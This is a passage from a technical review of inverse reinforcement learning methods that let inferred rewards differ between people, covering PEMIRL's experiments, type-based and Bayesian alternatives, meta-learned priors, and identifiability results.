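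The margin over the other methods is less impressive, because each had a known reason to fail. AIRL could not represent which goal the demonstration showed, and Meta-InfoGAIL's classifier becomes uninformative as its policy improves. A conference reviewer of Yu and colleagues' paper wrote that none of the comparison methods was properly equipped for this test, but accepted that there was little else to compare with.

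Another reviewer argued that the training data put the imitation methods at a disadvantage. The barrier never moved during training, so the context could only represent the goal. If the barrier had moved too, an imitation policy might have learned to adjust to it. The experiment shows that an inferred reward still works after a change that makes a policy trained in one fixed maze fail, but it didn't test a policy trained in many mazes.

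### Removing parts of the method

Yu and colleagues also repeated the shifted-maze test with parts of PEMIRL changed. Without the mutual-information term, the return fell from −14.1 to −39.2.

One reviewer's argument that the term might be unnecessary did not hold in this maze. The reviewer expected the classifier to learn to use the context even without the term, because information about a demonstration's goal makes it easier to detect a policy heading elsewhere. The reviewer reasoned that the policy would then have to use the context too.

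The reason the term matters is less clear. If the model without the term had only ignored the context, it should have done about as well as AIRL, which scored −29.1 in the main experiment. It did considerably worse, so removing the term may also have disrupted training in some other way.

The number of dimensions in the context had a smaller effect. Yu and colleagues put the true number at three, though two coordinates are enough to locate a goal on a flat floor. The method scored −10.6 with one dimension, −14.1 with three, and −15.4 with five. All three beat the best imitation policy, so a user doesn't need to know the right number in advance.

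PEMIRL scored −9.0 in the main shifted-maze experiment and −14.1 in these follow-up tests. That difference is larger than the one between one dimension and three, so the results don't show that one dimension is best.

The scores also don't show that the context recovered the true structure of the tasks, because the return depends on where the policy ends up, not on how the context represents the goal. A single number in the context could encode a goal's position along a winding line through the maze, or only how far left or right the goal is. Yu and colleagues also plotted the learned reward across the maze and report that it picks out goals absent from the training data. This is evidence about the reward for a given context, but not about what each number in the context means. A researcher could test that by trying to predict the true coordinates of new goals from the context alone.

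The last of these tests added randomness, because PEMIRL's derivation assumes that actions have deterministic outcomes. Yu and colleagues shifted each move by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 cm, in a 60 by 100 cm maze. PEMIRL scored −17.4, against −30.6 for Meta-IL. These small shifts don't test the risk-seeking bias much, since no choice in the maze resembles a gamble between a large gain and nothing.

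### How new were the new tasks?

The reviewers also questioned how much the models had to generalise. In Ant, the models didn't have to generalise, because both directions appeared in training. In the other domains, the test goals were probably close to some of the training goals. If 100 training goals were scattered at random over a floor of 60 by 100 cm, a new goal would be about 4 cm from the nearest one on average, and closer if the goals covered only part of the floor.

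A later test on harder tasks gave much worse results. *Generalize and Guide* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) compared ten methods on nine tasks, including a maze, stacking blocks, opening a drawer and pulling a lever. An agent had to learn one target task from a few demonstrations of it and additional demonstrations of related tasks. Starting positions varied, and the arrangement of the objects also varied in most tasks.

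| Method | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Liu and Zhang's method | 81.2% |
| Behavioural cloning conditioned on a demonstration | 40.7% |
| AIRL trained on several tasks | 26.1% |
| PEMIRL | 11.0% |

PEMIRL did better than multi-task AIRL on only one of the nine tasks, opening a drawer. Liu and Zhang attribute this to the amount of training PEMIRL needs. It learns a reward for a whole family of tasks, which is an inefficient way to learn one task within a fixed training budget. Many of the tasks also had different dynamics, which PEMIRL isn't designed for. Liu and Zhang were also testing their own method, in a setting they had designed for it.

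These conditions make the comparison a poor guide to what PEMIRL could do with more training. But the result shows that success with 100 similar goals in one maze doesn't guarantee success when the scene also varies. It also gives some support to simple imitation, because Liu and Zhang found it harder to infer a reliable reward than to learn a policy directly when demonstrations were few and scenes varied.

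### Tasks with several stages

PEMIRL's policy has to learn each task as a whole, which is hard when a task has several stages. *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Tamboli and colleagues, 2023) splits the policy into two levels. At each step, a high-level policy chooses a skill, such as speeding up, and a low-level policy chooses an action that suits the skill. One latent context describes the task and stays fixed, while another describes the current skill and can change at every step. A separate information term for each context keeps the policy from ignoring it.

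The researchers tested the method in simulation on three robots and a kitchen. In the kitchen, human demonstrators had carried out 24 sequences of four chores, such as moving a kettle or opening a cabinet. To measure what the task context contributed, the researchers also trained a version that had the two-level policy but no task context.

| Average return | Half-cheetah | Walker | Ant | Kitchen |
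|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the context determines | Target speed | Robot's mass | Goal position | Order of chores |
| Demonstrator | 377 | 400 | 1,593 | 400 |
| With task context | 293 | 358 | 1,531 | 353 |
| Without task context | 127 | 225 | 534 | 84 |

In all four domains, the version with the task context came within about a quarter of the demonstrator's return and beat PEMIRL and SMILe, a method that Ghasemipour and colleagues trained on grouped demonstrations. Its lead was largest in Ant and the kitchen, the hardest domains.

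These scores measure the policy rather than the encoder or the reward. For each test task, Chen, Tamboli and colleagues gave the policy the correct context instead of inferring it from a demonstration. They used the encoder in training but didn't test how accurately it could infer a new demonstrator's context.

The walker result shows that a latent context can improve a model even when all the demonstrators want the same thing, so a context does not necessarily represent preferences. Every walker had the same target speeds, and only body mass varied. Adding a context still raised the return from 225 to 358, because a heavy robot has to move differently from a light one. With human walkers, a model might similarly attribute the effects of a bad knee to a dislike of hills, unless the recorded state included the knee.

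### Large populations

In the experiments so far, each demonstrator acts alone. But drivers, shoppers and people avoiding an infection respond to what others do, and the number of possible interactions grows exponentially with the number of people. A mean field game simplifies this by having each person respond to the population's distribution instead of to each individual. Chen, Lin and colleagues combined this approximation with PEMIRL and gave each population a context that its members share.

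The simulated tests use three games, each with two possible contexts. In one, people choose at each step whether to go out or keep their distance from others. Being infected reduces a person's reward by 1 per step, and keeping their distance reduces it by either 0.5 or 1, depending on the context. In the second game, which involves protecting computers from malware, the context sets the penalty for an infection. In the third, which involves investing in product quality, it sets the cost of investing.

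These contexts are closer to human preferences than a goal position, because they determine how strongly people weigh one thing against another. The researchers also compared the learned policy's action probabilities with the demonstrators', since a large difference would reveal an exaggerated preference. Their method came close to the demonstrators in both action probabilities and return, while two methods without a context did much worse. But neither of those methods could represent two different rewards, and telling two contexts apart is much easier than placing a person on a continuous scale.

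Chen, Lin and colleagues then applied the method to taxi pricing, using a month of trip records from part of Queens, New York. They divided the area into a 10 by 10 grid, simulated ten-hour shifts, and assumed two contexts to represent drivers' differing preferences. In one setting, average profit rose by 2.8%, or about 13 cents a ride, while the number of passengers fell by 0.4%. Most of the lost passengers were on short trips.

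The taxi result provides little evidence about real drivers' preferences. The records don't identify individual taxis, so the researchers couldn't follow any driver from one trip to the next. They also calculated the profits with a function that already included the two assumed contexts. An independent check would need to show that real drivers fall into two such groups.

### From goals to people

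Most of these tests varied a goal, a direction or a speed. PEMIRL's information term can exaggerate preferences, but such tests would hardly reveal this, because doubling the reward for being near a goal doesn't move the goal.

The researchers also built the differences into the tasks, so there were always differences to find. A useful further test would give the encoder demonstrations from agents with identical rewards but different starting points or abilities. A model of preferences should assign them all the same reward. Nobody knows beforehand how much real people's preferences differ, so detecting false differences could be as misleading as missing real ones.

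The demonstrators were simulated agents that had learned to do well on a known reward, except in the kitchen test, where they were people. The simulated agents fit IRL's assumptions far better than a person who is tired, distracted or unfamiliar with the area. Even in the kitchen test, the context represented the order of the chores, not the person doing them.

Knowing the true reward also made scoring easy, because the inferred reward could be compared with it directly. Researchers studying real people don't know the true reward, so they have to judge the inferred one indirectly, for example by how well it predicts choices that weren't used to fit the model.

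## What other designs let rewards differ between people?

PEMIRL represents each person by a short vector of numbers, and training determines what the numbers mean. Other methods differ in what they share across people and what they let vary by person. Some need more work for each new person, and others need a researcher to decide in advance which preferences are possible.

| Design | What people share | What is individual | What a new person requires |
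|---|---|---|---|
| Latent context (PEMIRL) | One reward network | A short vector | One or a few demonstrations and one pass through the encoder |
| Types | A small set of reward functions | The probability of belonging to each type | One or a few demonstrations and a quick calculation |
| Learned starting point | The initial weights of a reward network | All the final weights | A few demonstrations and some further training |
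| Common goal plus style | A reward for the task | A second reward network for each style | Adversarial training on labelled demonstrations, if the style is new |
| One policy for many rewards | A policy trained on a whole family of rewards | The settings of a reward formula | Recorded behaviour and a fit of those settings |

### Sorting behaviour into types

A simple alternative to a continuous context is to assume that behaviour comes in a few types, each with its own reward function. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, developed a method that finds the types from unlabelled trajectories. Each type's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the researcher chooses the number of types, K. The method starts with random weights and alternates between two steps:

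1. Using the current reward functions, calculate the probability that each trajectory belongs to each type.
2. Refit each type's reward to all the trajectories, counting each one in proportion to its probability of belonging to that type.

For a new trajectory τ, the reward functions stay fixed and Bayes' rule gives the probability of each type:

P(type k | τ) ∝ ρₖ × P(τ | reward k)

Here ρₖ is type k's share of the training trajectories. The method averages the types' rewards, weighted by these probabilities, and plans using the averaged reward. That plan has the highest expected reward, given the uncertainty about the type.

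Suppose training has found two equally common types that match walkers A and B, who take the flat route 90% and 10% of the time. Before a new walker has made any choices, the average difference in reward between the routes is zero, as in the pooled model. If the walker takes the flat route once, the probability that they are A's type rises to 90%, and the average difference rises to 1.8 in favor of the flat route. If they take it again, the probability rises to 99% and the difference to 2.1. A difference fitted to those two walks alone would be infinite, so most of the information in this estimate comes from the types learned in training.

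The method estimates rewards poorly for people who fall between types. Suppose a third walker takes the flat route on seven walks out of ten, which implies a difference in reward of about 0.8. Bayes' rule makes A's type 9⁴, or 6,561, times as probable as B's, so the method gives this walker A's value of 2.2. More walks in the same proportion make A's type even more probable. A continuous context could place this walker between A and B.

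Babeş-Vroman and colleagues first tried the method on a small grid with puddles. Five trajectories avoided the puddles and seven ignored them. With K set to 5, the method found two distinct policies and three copies, so setting K too high did little harm. It also divided ambiguous trajectories between the types instead of assigning each to only one.

In a harder test, one person drove a simulated car on a busy highway in four styles. In one style, the driver avoided collisions but was willing to leave the road, and in another, the driver hit every car. With up to two minutes of new driving in the first of these styles, the method did better than learning from the new driving alone or from all the driving pooled together. Because the driver was acting out assigned styles, the test shows that the method can use clear differences between styles, but it doesn't show that drivers naturally fall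 into types.

Like PEMIRL's context, a type belongs to a trajectory rather than a person. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues give the example of someone who drives carefully to the shops one day and rushes to a meeting the next. If the records show who produced each trajectory and each person's preferences are stable, a researcher can multiply the probabilities of all of a person's trajectories under each type. This requires no retraining, whereas PEMIRL's encoder would need it.

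The method starts with random weights and repeats IRL for every type in every round, so a good starting point can save computation. To get one, *LiMIIRL* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) groups the demonstrations by their features before the alternating steps begin.

### Letting the data set the number of types

Bayesian methods can avoid choosing K. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) links demonstrators through a prior distribution that expresses how similar their rewards are likely to be. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) uses a Dirichlet process, a prior that allows any number of types but favours reusing existing ones.

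Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, built on this approach. Their program goes through the trajectories repeatedly and reassigns each one at random, using these relative weights:

- for an existing type k: nₖ × P(τ | reward k)
- for a new type: α × P(τ | a randomly drawn reward)

Here nₖ is the number of other trajectories already in the type, and α controls how likely the program is to open a new type. The main tests set α to 5, so a type that already has ten trajectories starts with twice the weight of a new one. After each round of reassignments, the program adjusts every type's reward to fit the trajectories currently in it.

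Katupilla and Lakshminath tested the program on a 10 by 10 grid of coloured objects. Ten simulated trajectories came from an agent that liked red and disliked blue, and ten from an agent with the opposite tastes. They scored the program's grouping of the trajectories with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for random grouping. After 500 rounds the program had found two types and scored 1.0. A run of 100 rounds scored 0.80 and a run of 300 scored 0.46, so the perfect score may depend partly on when the program stopped.

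With a third type that liked black objects, the score fell to 0.58. The grid contained no blue objects, so the agent that liked blue could only avoid red. The researchers then tried a grid with all three colours, but the score was 0.48. The program briefly separated the three types, then kept merging the agents that liked blue and black because their paths overlapped. This merging conflicts with the paper's statement that the program found the right number of types in every run. It also shows that a flexible prior isn't enough when different rewards lead to similar paths, because the trajectories then contain little information that distinguishes the types.

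Even a perfect grouping doesn't guarantee correct rewards. In the two-type test, Katupilla and Lakshminath scaled the true and recovered feature weights to length one and measured the distance between them. The average distance was 1.36, close to the 1.41 between two sets of weights at right angles, which have no overall similarity. The program sorted the trajectories perfectly, but by this measure its estimates of what each type wanted were little better than random. Some of the error may be harmless, because different weights can produce the same behaviour. Still, such a large distance is hard to reconcile with the researchers' description of the important weights as accurately recovered.

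The 2026 paper's main addition was splitting the work between several processors. Using eight cut the time for 100 rounds from 41 seconds to 9, but the grouping score fell from 0.80 to 0.14. With 16, the score was 0.04, no better than chance. Each processor adjusted the rewards separately, and the program treated two versions of a type as the same only if their weights agreed to within a millionth, so small differences split one type into many. The researchers propose leaving all reward updates to a single processor, which should fix this.

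### A learned starting point

Types limit a new person to rewards that resemble those already found. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead train a separate reward network for each new task, but learn a good set of initial weights for it. Their method divides each training task's demonstrations into two groups. It starts from the shared weights θ and takes a step that improves the fit to the first group:

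φ = θ − α ∇L(θ)

L measures how badly the reward explains the demonstrations, and α is now the size of the step. The method then checks how well the adjusted weights φ explain the second group and changes θ to improve that result. The shared weights only need to become a good reward for a task after a little training on it.

Stopping after a few steps keeps the new reward fairly close to θ, so the starting point works like a prior belief about what people want. The match is exact for a simple model with a quadratic loss, where the prior is a bell curve centred on θ, but only rough for a deep network.

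Xu and colleagues tested the method on images of a simulated landscape with three objects, drawn from a set of 100. An agent had to reach one object, avoid the other two, and prefer some kinds of ground to others. After fitting the reward to a few demonstrations, the researchers rearranged the objects and computed the best policy for the learned reward, a test that a reward fitted only to the demonstrated path would fail.

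The learned starting point did clearly better than random initial weights with fewer than ten demonstrations, but training from random weights caught up at about 20. The advantage also held for objects that never appeared in training, which would be hard to handle with a fixed set of types.

The starting point has to be learned specifically for adapting to new tasks. Xu and colleagues also tried ordinary pre-training, which fits one reward to all the training tasks and then adjusts it to a new task, but this did worse than starting from random weights. This is probably because the tasks conflict, since the goal in one may be an obstacle in another.

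### Fine-tuning or a single pass?

Fine-tuning takes more computation than encoding when adapting to a new task. A context encoder needs only one pass through a network. In Xu and colleagues' method, each fine-tuning step requires working out the best policy for the current reward, which is feasible on a small grid with known dynamics, and results kept improving for up to 20 steps.

The difference in computation grows when the exact calculation is impossible. Gleave and Habryka combined a learned starting point with AIRL, so every new task required another round of adversarial training. Ghasemipour and colleagues criticise this method for needing a lot of computation both in training and afterwards. They also note that the hardest problem it was tried on was a version of Mountain Car, in which a car moves along a single line.

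In return, fine-tuning can use more data to correct the shared model. It can change every weight in the reward network, so a person with unusual tastes can eventually get an unusual reward, whereas an encoder can only choose among rewards that the shared network already represents. A hundred walks by the person who follows the dogs won't add that preference to a frozen network, but fine-tuning on those walks might. However, fine-tuning doesn't produce a short vector for comparing people.

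Xu and colleagues compared their method with two models that process the demonstrations in a single pass. Both fitted the original scene well but did poorly after the objects moved, and needed at least ten demonstrations to improve. This is weak evidence against latent-context IRL, because neither model had PEMIRL's information term. One of them also received the demonstration as a map of visited squares, which made it easy to memorise locations, whereas a context of a few numbers can store less detail about them.

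A researcher could also combine the two approaches by using the encoder's estimate for a new person and fine-tuning the reward once more demonstrations are available.

### A common goal and a personal style

People doing the same job often share a goal but pursue it in different ways. Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, cite an earlier finding that airline pilots flew the same prescribed plan so differently that it was more practical to learn from one flight and ignore the rest. Their own method keeps all the data by splitting each reward into two parts:

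Rᵢ(s, a) = R₀(s, a) + αᵢ R̃ᵢ(s, a)

R₀ is the reward for the task, which everyone shares. R̃ᵢ is the reward for style i, and αᵢ sets how much the style matters. Each part is a separate neural network, and the method trains them together with AIRL.

The data alone can't determine this split, because moving some reward from the shared part to every style leaves all the totals unchanged. The method therefore penalises large style rewards, which pushes whatever the demonstrators have in common into R₀. This reflects an assumption that everyone puts the task before their style. The penalty also means that the "task" includes any preference most demonstrators share. If nine walkers in ten dislike hills, the method keeps style rewards smallest by treating that dislike as part of the goal of walking home, and the tenth walker's liking for hills as style.

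Chen, Paleja and colleagues tested the method first on simulated agents with known rewards. One group of agents balanced a pole on a cart in 20 different ways, for example by leaning it to one side. The other group moved a one-legged robot forward by hopping or crawling. The table shows how closely the learned rewards correlated with the true ones.

| Correlation with the true reward | Split reward | AIRL |
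|---|---|---|
| Task, pole | 0.998 | 0.51 |
| Task, one-legged robot | 0.943 | 0.89 |
| Style, pole (average of 20) | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Style, hopping | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Style, crawling | 0.93 | 0.82 |

The largest gain is in the task reward for the pole. AIRL mixed the goal of keeping the pole upright with the habits of particular agents, while the split method had plenty of evidence from 20 styles to separate the two. For the style rewards, the researchers trained AIRL separately on each style, and the gain was smaller. In the pole task, this smaller gain was significant in a one-tailed test (p = 0.043) but would not be in a two-tailed test at the usual 5% level.

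The simulated data also matched the method's assumption that each true reward is the sum of a shared part and a style part. The researchers created the styles by training agents on the task reward plus a bonus for behaving differently from one another. A person's style may not fit this formula. If someone enjoys hills only when they are not in a hurry to get home, for example, their style depends on their goal.

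In the human test, ten graduate students moved a robot arm by hand to return table tennis balls with three strokes: push, slice and topspin. They recorded each stroke three times on the forehand and three times on the backhand. After 30 minutes of training per stroke, the robot hit 83% of the balls fed to it. With topspin, its best stroke, it returned 90% successfully.

This task has no true reward, so Chen, Paleja and colleagues checked the shared reward indirectly. It averaged 1.48 on successful demonstrations and 1.28 on the same recordings altered so that the return failed. The shared reward had therefore learned something about returning the ball, whichever stroke the demonstrator used.

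In the table-tennis study, the researchers told the students which stroke to use, kept only recordings that resembled it, and gave the method the stroke labels, so the study didn't measure the students' own preferences. All ten students' topspin strokes count as one style, even if each student played the stroke differently. To model the students individually, the method would need a style network for each student, trained on that student's few recordings. A latent context m could replace these networks. The reward would become R₀(s, a) + R̃(s, a, m), and an encoder would estimate m for each new person.

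*Repeated inverse reinforcement learning*, an earlier approach that Chen, Paleja and colleagues discuss, observes one person doing several tasks, rather than several people doing one, and looks for a preference that the person brings to all of them. Its drawback is that the reward for each task must already be known.

### Contexts with a known meaning

In *Contextual Policies Enable Efficient and Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Populations*, Tanskanen, Rajani and colleagues (2024) first choose an interpretable reward formula, which gives the context a known meaning. Their example is automated video game testing, where a studio might want to know how players with different aims would play.

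Ordinary IRL has to solve a reinforcement learning problem for every player. Tanskanen and colleagues instead train one policy in advance for all the rewards the formula allows. The policy takes the formula's settings as input and learns to play well under each combination. Fitting a player then means finding the settings that best explain the recorded play, with no further reinforcement learning.

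For the walkers, the only setting would be how much someone dislikes hills. The policy would learn how someone walks at every value from strong liking to strong dislike. A researcher would then look for the value at which the policy takes the flat route as often as walker A does. Unlike PEMIRL's model, the policy can't ignore this context in training, because the rewards it earns depend on it.

In a navigation task and the battle game Derk, the method recovered the distinct preferences of simulated players and took substantially less time than adversarial IRL. This time saving depends on having many players, since learning to play well for a whole family of rewards takes more work than for one. Real players' preferences are harder to list in advance than those of simulated players. If someone plays to amuse their friends and the reward formula has no term for that, the method will attribute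 their behaviour to the terms it does have.

In some problems the researcher can observe the context. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs*, Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues (2019) learn a function from observed contexts to rewards, and apply it to records of physicians treating patients with sepsis. The function can predict rewards for a new context without any demonstrations from it. In the walking example, a model could predict how people feel about hills from their age or fitness, but it would give two equally fit people of the same age the same reward. A latent context is useful for differences that the observed features don't explain.

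### A personal policy is not yet a personal reward

Some methods with a latent context imitate people's behavior without learning their rewards. Yunzhu Li, Jiaming Song and Stefano Ermon introduced one of these, InfoGAIL, in 2017. It adds a latent variable to generative adversarial imitation learning so that one policy can reproduce several styles of behavior. As in PEMIRL, an extra term encourages the policy to behave in ways that reveal the variable. Xu and colleagues group InfoGAIL with methods that resemble IRL but don't aim to recover a reward.

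After the roadworks in the walking example, such a policy would still take walker A's flat route 90% of the time, while A's reward function predicts 77%. A researcher could recover A's reward difference from the policy's probabilities, but only because the example has a single choice. In longer problems, the probabilities give differences in value, which combines immediate and later rewards, and separating the two requires the dynamics or another round of IRL.

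SMILe, Ghasemipour and colleagues' method, is harder to classify as reward learning or imitation learning. Its classifier takes the context as input and supplies the policy's training signal. Chen, Tamboli and colleagues say that SMILe and PEMIRL both recover a reward for each task as well as a policy. But Ghasemipour and colleagues evaluated only the policies, and they write that methods that recover only a policy are more accurately called imitation learning. A researcher could test whether SMILe's classifier works as a reward by freezing it and training a new policy on it, but the similar classifier in Meta-InfoGAIL failed that test in the shifted maze.

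Good imitation also doesn't show that a method has recovered an accurate reward. Behavioural cloning learns what to do only in the states that the demonstrator visited, so a small mistake can lead it to unfamiliar states, where it makes larger mistakes. Adversarial methods also train the policy to visit the same states as the demonstrator, and Ghasemipour and colleagues attribute their success to this rather than to recovering a reward. SMILe, which is adversarial, could therefore have outperformed cloning without an accurate reward. Its average error was 0.18, against 0.93 for cloning, when a simulated robot had to match a target speed between 0 and 3, with four demonstrations per training task.

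The same problem affects methods that do condition the reward on a person. *Multi-agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Latent Variables* (Gruver, Song and colleagues, 2020) gave each car or aircraft in real traffic data a latent context, on which both the reward and the policy depended. Instead of using PEMIRL's information term, it required the policy to reconstruct each trajectory from the context inferred from that trajectory. The context reduced the average error in predicted position from 5.03 to 4.93 metres for cars on highways, and from 670 to 596 metres for aircraft near airports. Those errors measure the policy's accuracy, so a model with a personal policy and no personal reward might have done just as well.

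## When does behaviour determine a person's preferences?

A model can predict a person's behaviour perfectly and still have the wrong reward function, because different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. More demonstrations of the same kind won't correct the error. A reward is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. Real demonstrations are scarce, which adds further problems, but suppose for now that a researcher knows the transition dynamics and has watched walker A for long enough to know the probability of every action in every state.

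### One person in one environment

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. If the number of steps doesn't depend on what the person does, adding a constant to every reward leaves their behaviour unchanged. But if a walk ends on arrival, a bonus for every step would make longer routes more attractive. If the person always takes the best action, multiplying every reward by a positive number also leaves their behaviour unchanged. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) treats both changes as a choice of units. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 express the same preferences as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

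Potential-based shaping causes more trouble. It adds γh(s′) − h(s) to the reward, which has the same form as AIRL's shaping term. The function h can assign any number to each state, called the state's potential. Suppose a park has a potential of 5 and everywhere else has 0. With γ at one, shaping adds a bonus of 5 for entering the park and a penalty of 5 for leaving it. These cancel on any walk home through the park, so the total reward is the same as before and the walker's choices don't change. But someone who looked only at the bonus would conclude that the walker loves parks.

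Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the best policies in every environment, provided that the bonus depends on where a move actually leads. That guarantee is lost when a model attaches the bonus to the action instead. The action-based reward in Fu and colleagues' three-state example is a shaped version of the true reward. It moves the reward for being in state A back to the action that led there, so it failed when the two actions were swapped.

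Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much freedom remains for a person who chooses as the maximum-entropy model assumes. Pick any number v(s) for each state. Exactly one reward function then makes the observed policy π optimal and gives each state the value v(s):

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, γ is the discount factor, and λ is the amount of noise in the person's choices. The observed policy places no restriction on v. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of n × k numbers, but the policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to one, so n numbers remain free. On the Pittsburgh road map, an unrestricted reward would have more than 300,000 free numbers. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement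 Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, and adds that behaviour can't determine rewards for situations that never arise.

A researcher can remove the freedom by making assumptions. Economists often fix the reward of one "anchor" action in every state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) traces this approach to Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar. For the walkers, the anchor could be standing still, with a reward of zero everywhere. This supplies the n missing numbers, but they will be wrong if the walker enjoys standing at a viewpoint.

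A deadline can also provide the missing information. On the last step before it, the person's choices depend only on the immediate reward and the value of the final state. Cao and colleagues prove that, if the values of the final states are known, the way choices change as time runs out can determine the reward up to a constant. If outcomes are certain and the person can wait at the starting point, the deadline only has to allow one step more than it takes to reach the farthest state. The proof assumes that the reward doesn't change as the deadline approaches.

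### The same person somewhere else

Watching walker A in a second environment can also determine the reward up to a constant. Each environment has its own unknown values, v for the first and ṽ for the second, but the reward is the same in both. Setting the two formulas for f equal gives one equation for each combination of state and action, with two unknowns per state. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 equations and 20 unknowns. Cao and colleagues prove that these equations determine the reward up to a constant if the environments differ enough in their dynamics or if the person discounts the future differently in each.

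In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) give a test for whether two environments differ enough to identify the reward. They arrange the equations' coefficients in a matrix and compute its rank, the number of linearly independent equations. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2n − 1, or 19 in this example. The matrix contains only the dynamics and the discount factors, so a researcher can run the test before collecting any demonstrations. A second city with the same layout as the first would fail the test. The paper also extends the test to more than two environments and to rewards built from known features, which have fewer unknowns.

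An experimenter who can choose the environments does better still. Amin and Singh show that if the experimenter can choose any dynamics, a small, logarithmically growing number of experiments can determine an optimal agent's reward up to its units.

No number of environments is enough to determine a person's full reward if the state includes something the person can't affect, such as the weather. Walker A may love or hate sunshine, but A's route doesn't change how much sun there is, so the feeling doesn't affect A's behaviour. Rolland and colleagues prove that in such cases no number of demonstrators is enough to identify the full reward. The missing part isn't needed to predict routes, but an assistant would need it to decide whether to offer A a job in a sunnier city.

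These theorems assume that the demonstrators in the different environments share one reward. Observing walker A in one city and walker B in another doesn't meet this assumption, because they want different things. The researcher has to observe A in both cities, or find someone else with A's tastes. PEMIRL's model assumes the same dynamics for everyone, so it doesn't include this kind of variation between environments.

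PEMIRL instead relies on a reward g that depends only on the state, in which case one environment can be enough. Because the reward for being in a state is the same whichever action the person takes, subtracting the formula for one action from the formula for another removes f and leaves equations for v alone. Fu and colleagues' proof required each action to have only one possible outcome in a given state, but Cao and colleagues' version allows random outcomes. It requires that the actions lead to sufficiently different states and that the true reward depend only on the state.

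### The numbers in a context have no fixed meaning

With unlimited data on every person, a researcher could fit each reward separately, so a latent context adds nothing to what behaviour can determine about any one of them. It does add a new ambiguity, which affects comparisons between people. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features:

f(s, a, m) = m · φ(s, a)

Here φ(s, a) is a list of features that the network has learned, such as steepness and traffic, and m is the person's list of weights. Now take any invertible matrix A. Replace every person's context m with Am, and replace the features φ with A⁻ᵀφ, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of A's transpose. The new reward is

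(Am) · (A⁻ᵀφ) = mᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀφ = m · φ

Each person's reward is the same as before for every state and action. If the encoder and the policy also use the new contexts, no demonstration can distinguish the two models.

Distances between people can change, however. Suppose three walkers have these weights for steepness and traffic:

| | Original context | Steepness weight divided by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Walker P | (−2, 0) | (−0.67, 0) |
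| Walker Q | (−2, 2) | (−0.67, 2) |
| Walker R | (1, 0) | (0.33, 0) |
| Distance from P to Q | 2 | 2 |
| Distance from P to R | 3 | 1 |

Multiplying the steepness feature by 3 compensates for the smaller weights, so all three rewards are unchanged. But P's nearest neighbour is Q in the first model and R in the second, even though P and R disagree about whether hills are good. A researcher who grouped people by their contexts would get different groups from two equivalent models.

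A matrix can also mix the coordinates, so that each one combines attitudes to hills and traffic. Training that pushes the contexts towards a standard bell curve would limit stretching but not rotation, because the curve has the same shape in every direction. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) proves a similar result for several objectives learned from comparisons. The data determine the objectives' total, but they determine the conflicts between objectives only up to scale and, with three or more objectives, up to rotation and reflection.

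Neural networks allow even more freedom in how contexts are assigned to people. Any reversible relabelling of the contexts, including a nonlinear one, leaves each person's reward unchanged as long as the reward network undoes it. If the model also has a reward term that everyone shares, that term can offset a shift in all the contexts, so a context of zero doesn't represent a neutral person.

Shaping also makes the comparison harder. In PEMIRL the shaping term h depends on the context, so two people can have different contexts but the same g, the part that represents what they want. One might have the bonus for entering the park and the penalty for leaving it, while the other has neither. PEMIRL's information term discourages such differences, because the encoder can't recover them from behaviour, but the model still allows them. It is safer to compare two people by optimising each person's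 inferred reward in the same test environments and checking where the resulting choices differ.

### Strong preferences or careful choices?

So far, the amount of noise in a person's choices, λ, has been known. The formulas in the earlier sections set it to 1 for everybody. With λ included, the two-route example becomes

r_flat − r_steep = λ × ln( P(flat) / P(steep) )

Walker A takes the flat route 90% of the time, so the difference in reward is 2.2 if λ is 1, 4.4 if λ is 2 and 1.1 if λ is 0.5. Doubling a person's reward has the same effect on behaviour as halving their choice noise. The same is true in longer problems, because doubling both λ and v in Cao and colleagues' formula doubles f and leaves π unchanged.

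Suppose walker C takes the flat route only 73% of the time. If λ is 1 for both A and C, C's difference in reward is 1.0, so C seems to mind hills less than half as much as A does. But C may be absent-minded, with a λ of 3. In that case the difference is 3.0, and C minds hills more than A does. We couldn't tell which is true even from an unlimited record of both walkers' routes.

One person's trade-offs don't have this problem. If C is equally likely to take a steep route or a flat one that is 200 metres longer, C dislikes the hill as much as the extra 200 metres of walking, whatever the value of λ. The researcher can therefore learn that C would walk farther than A to avoid a hill, but not whether the hill bothers C more, because the extra walking may also bother them differently. Any method of combining people's preferences has to deal with this uncertainty.

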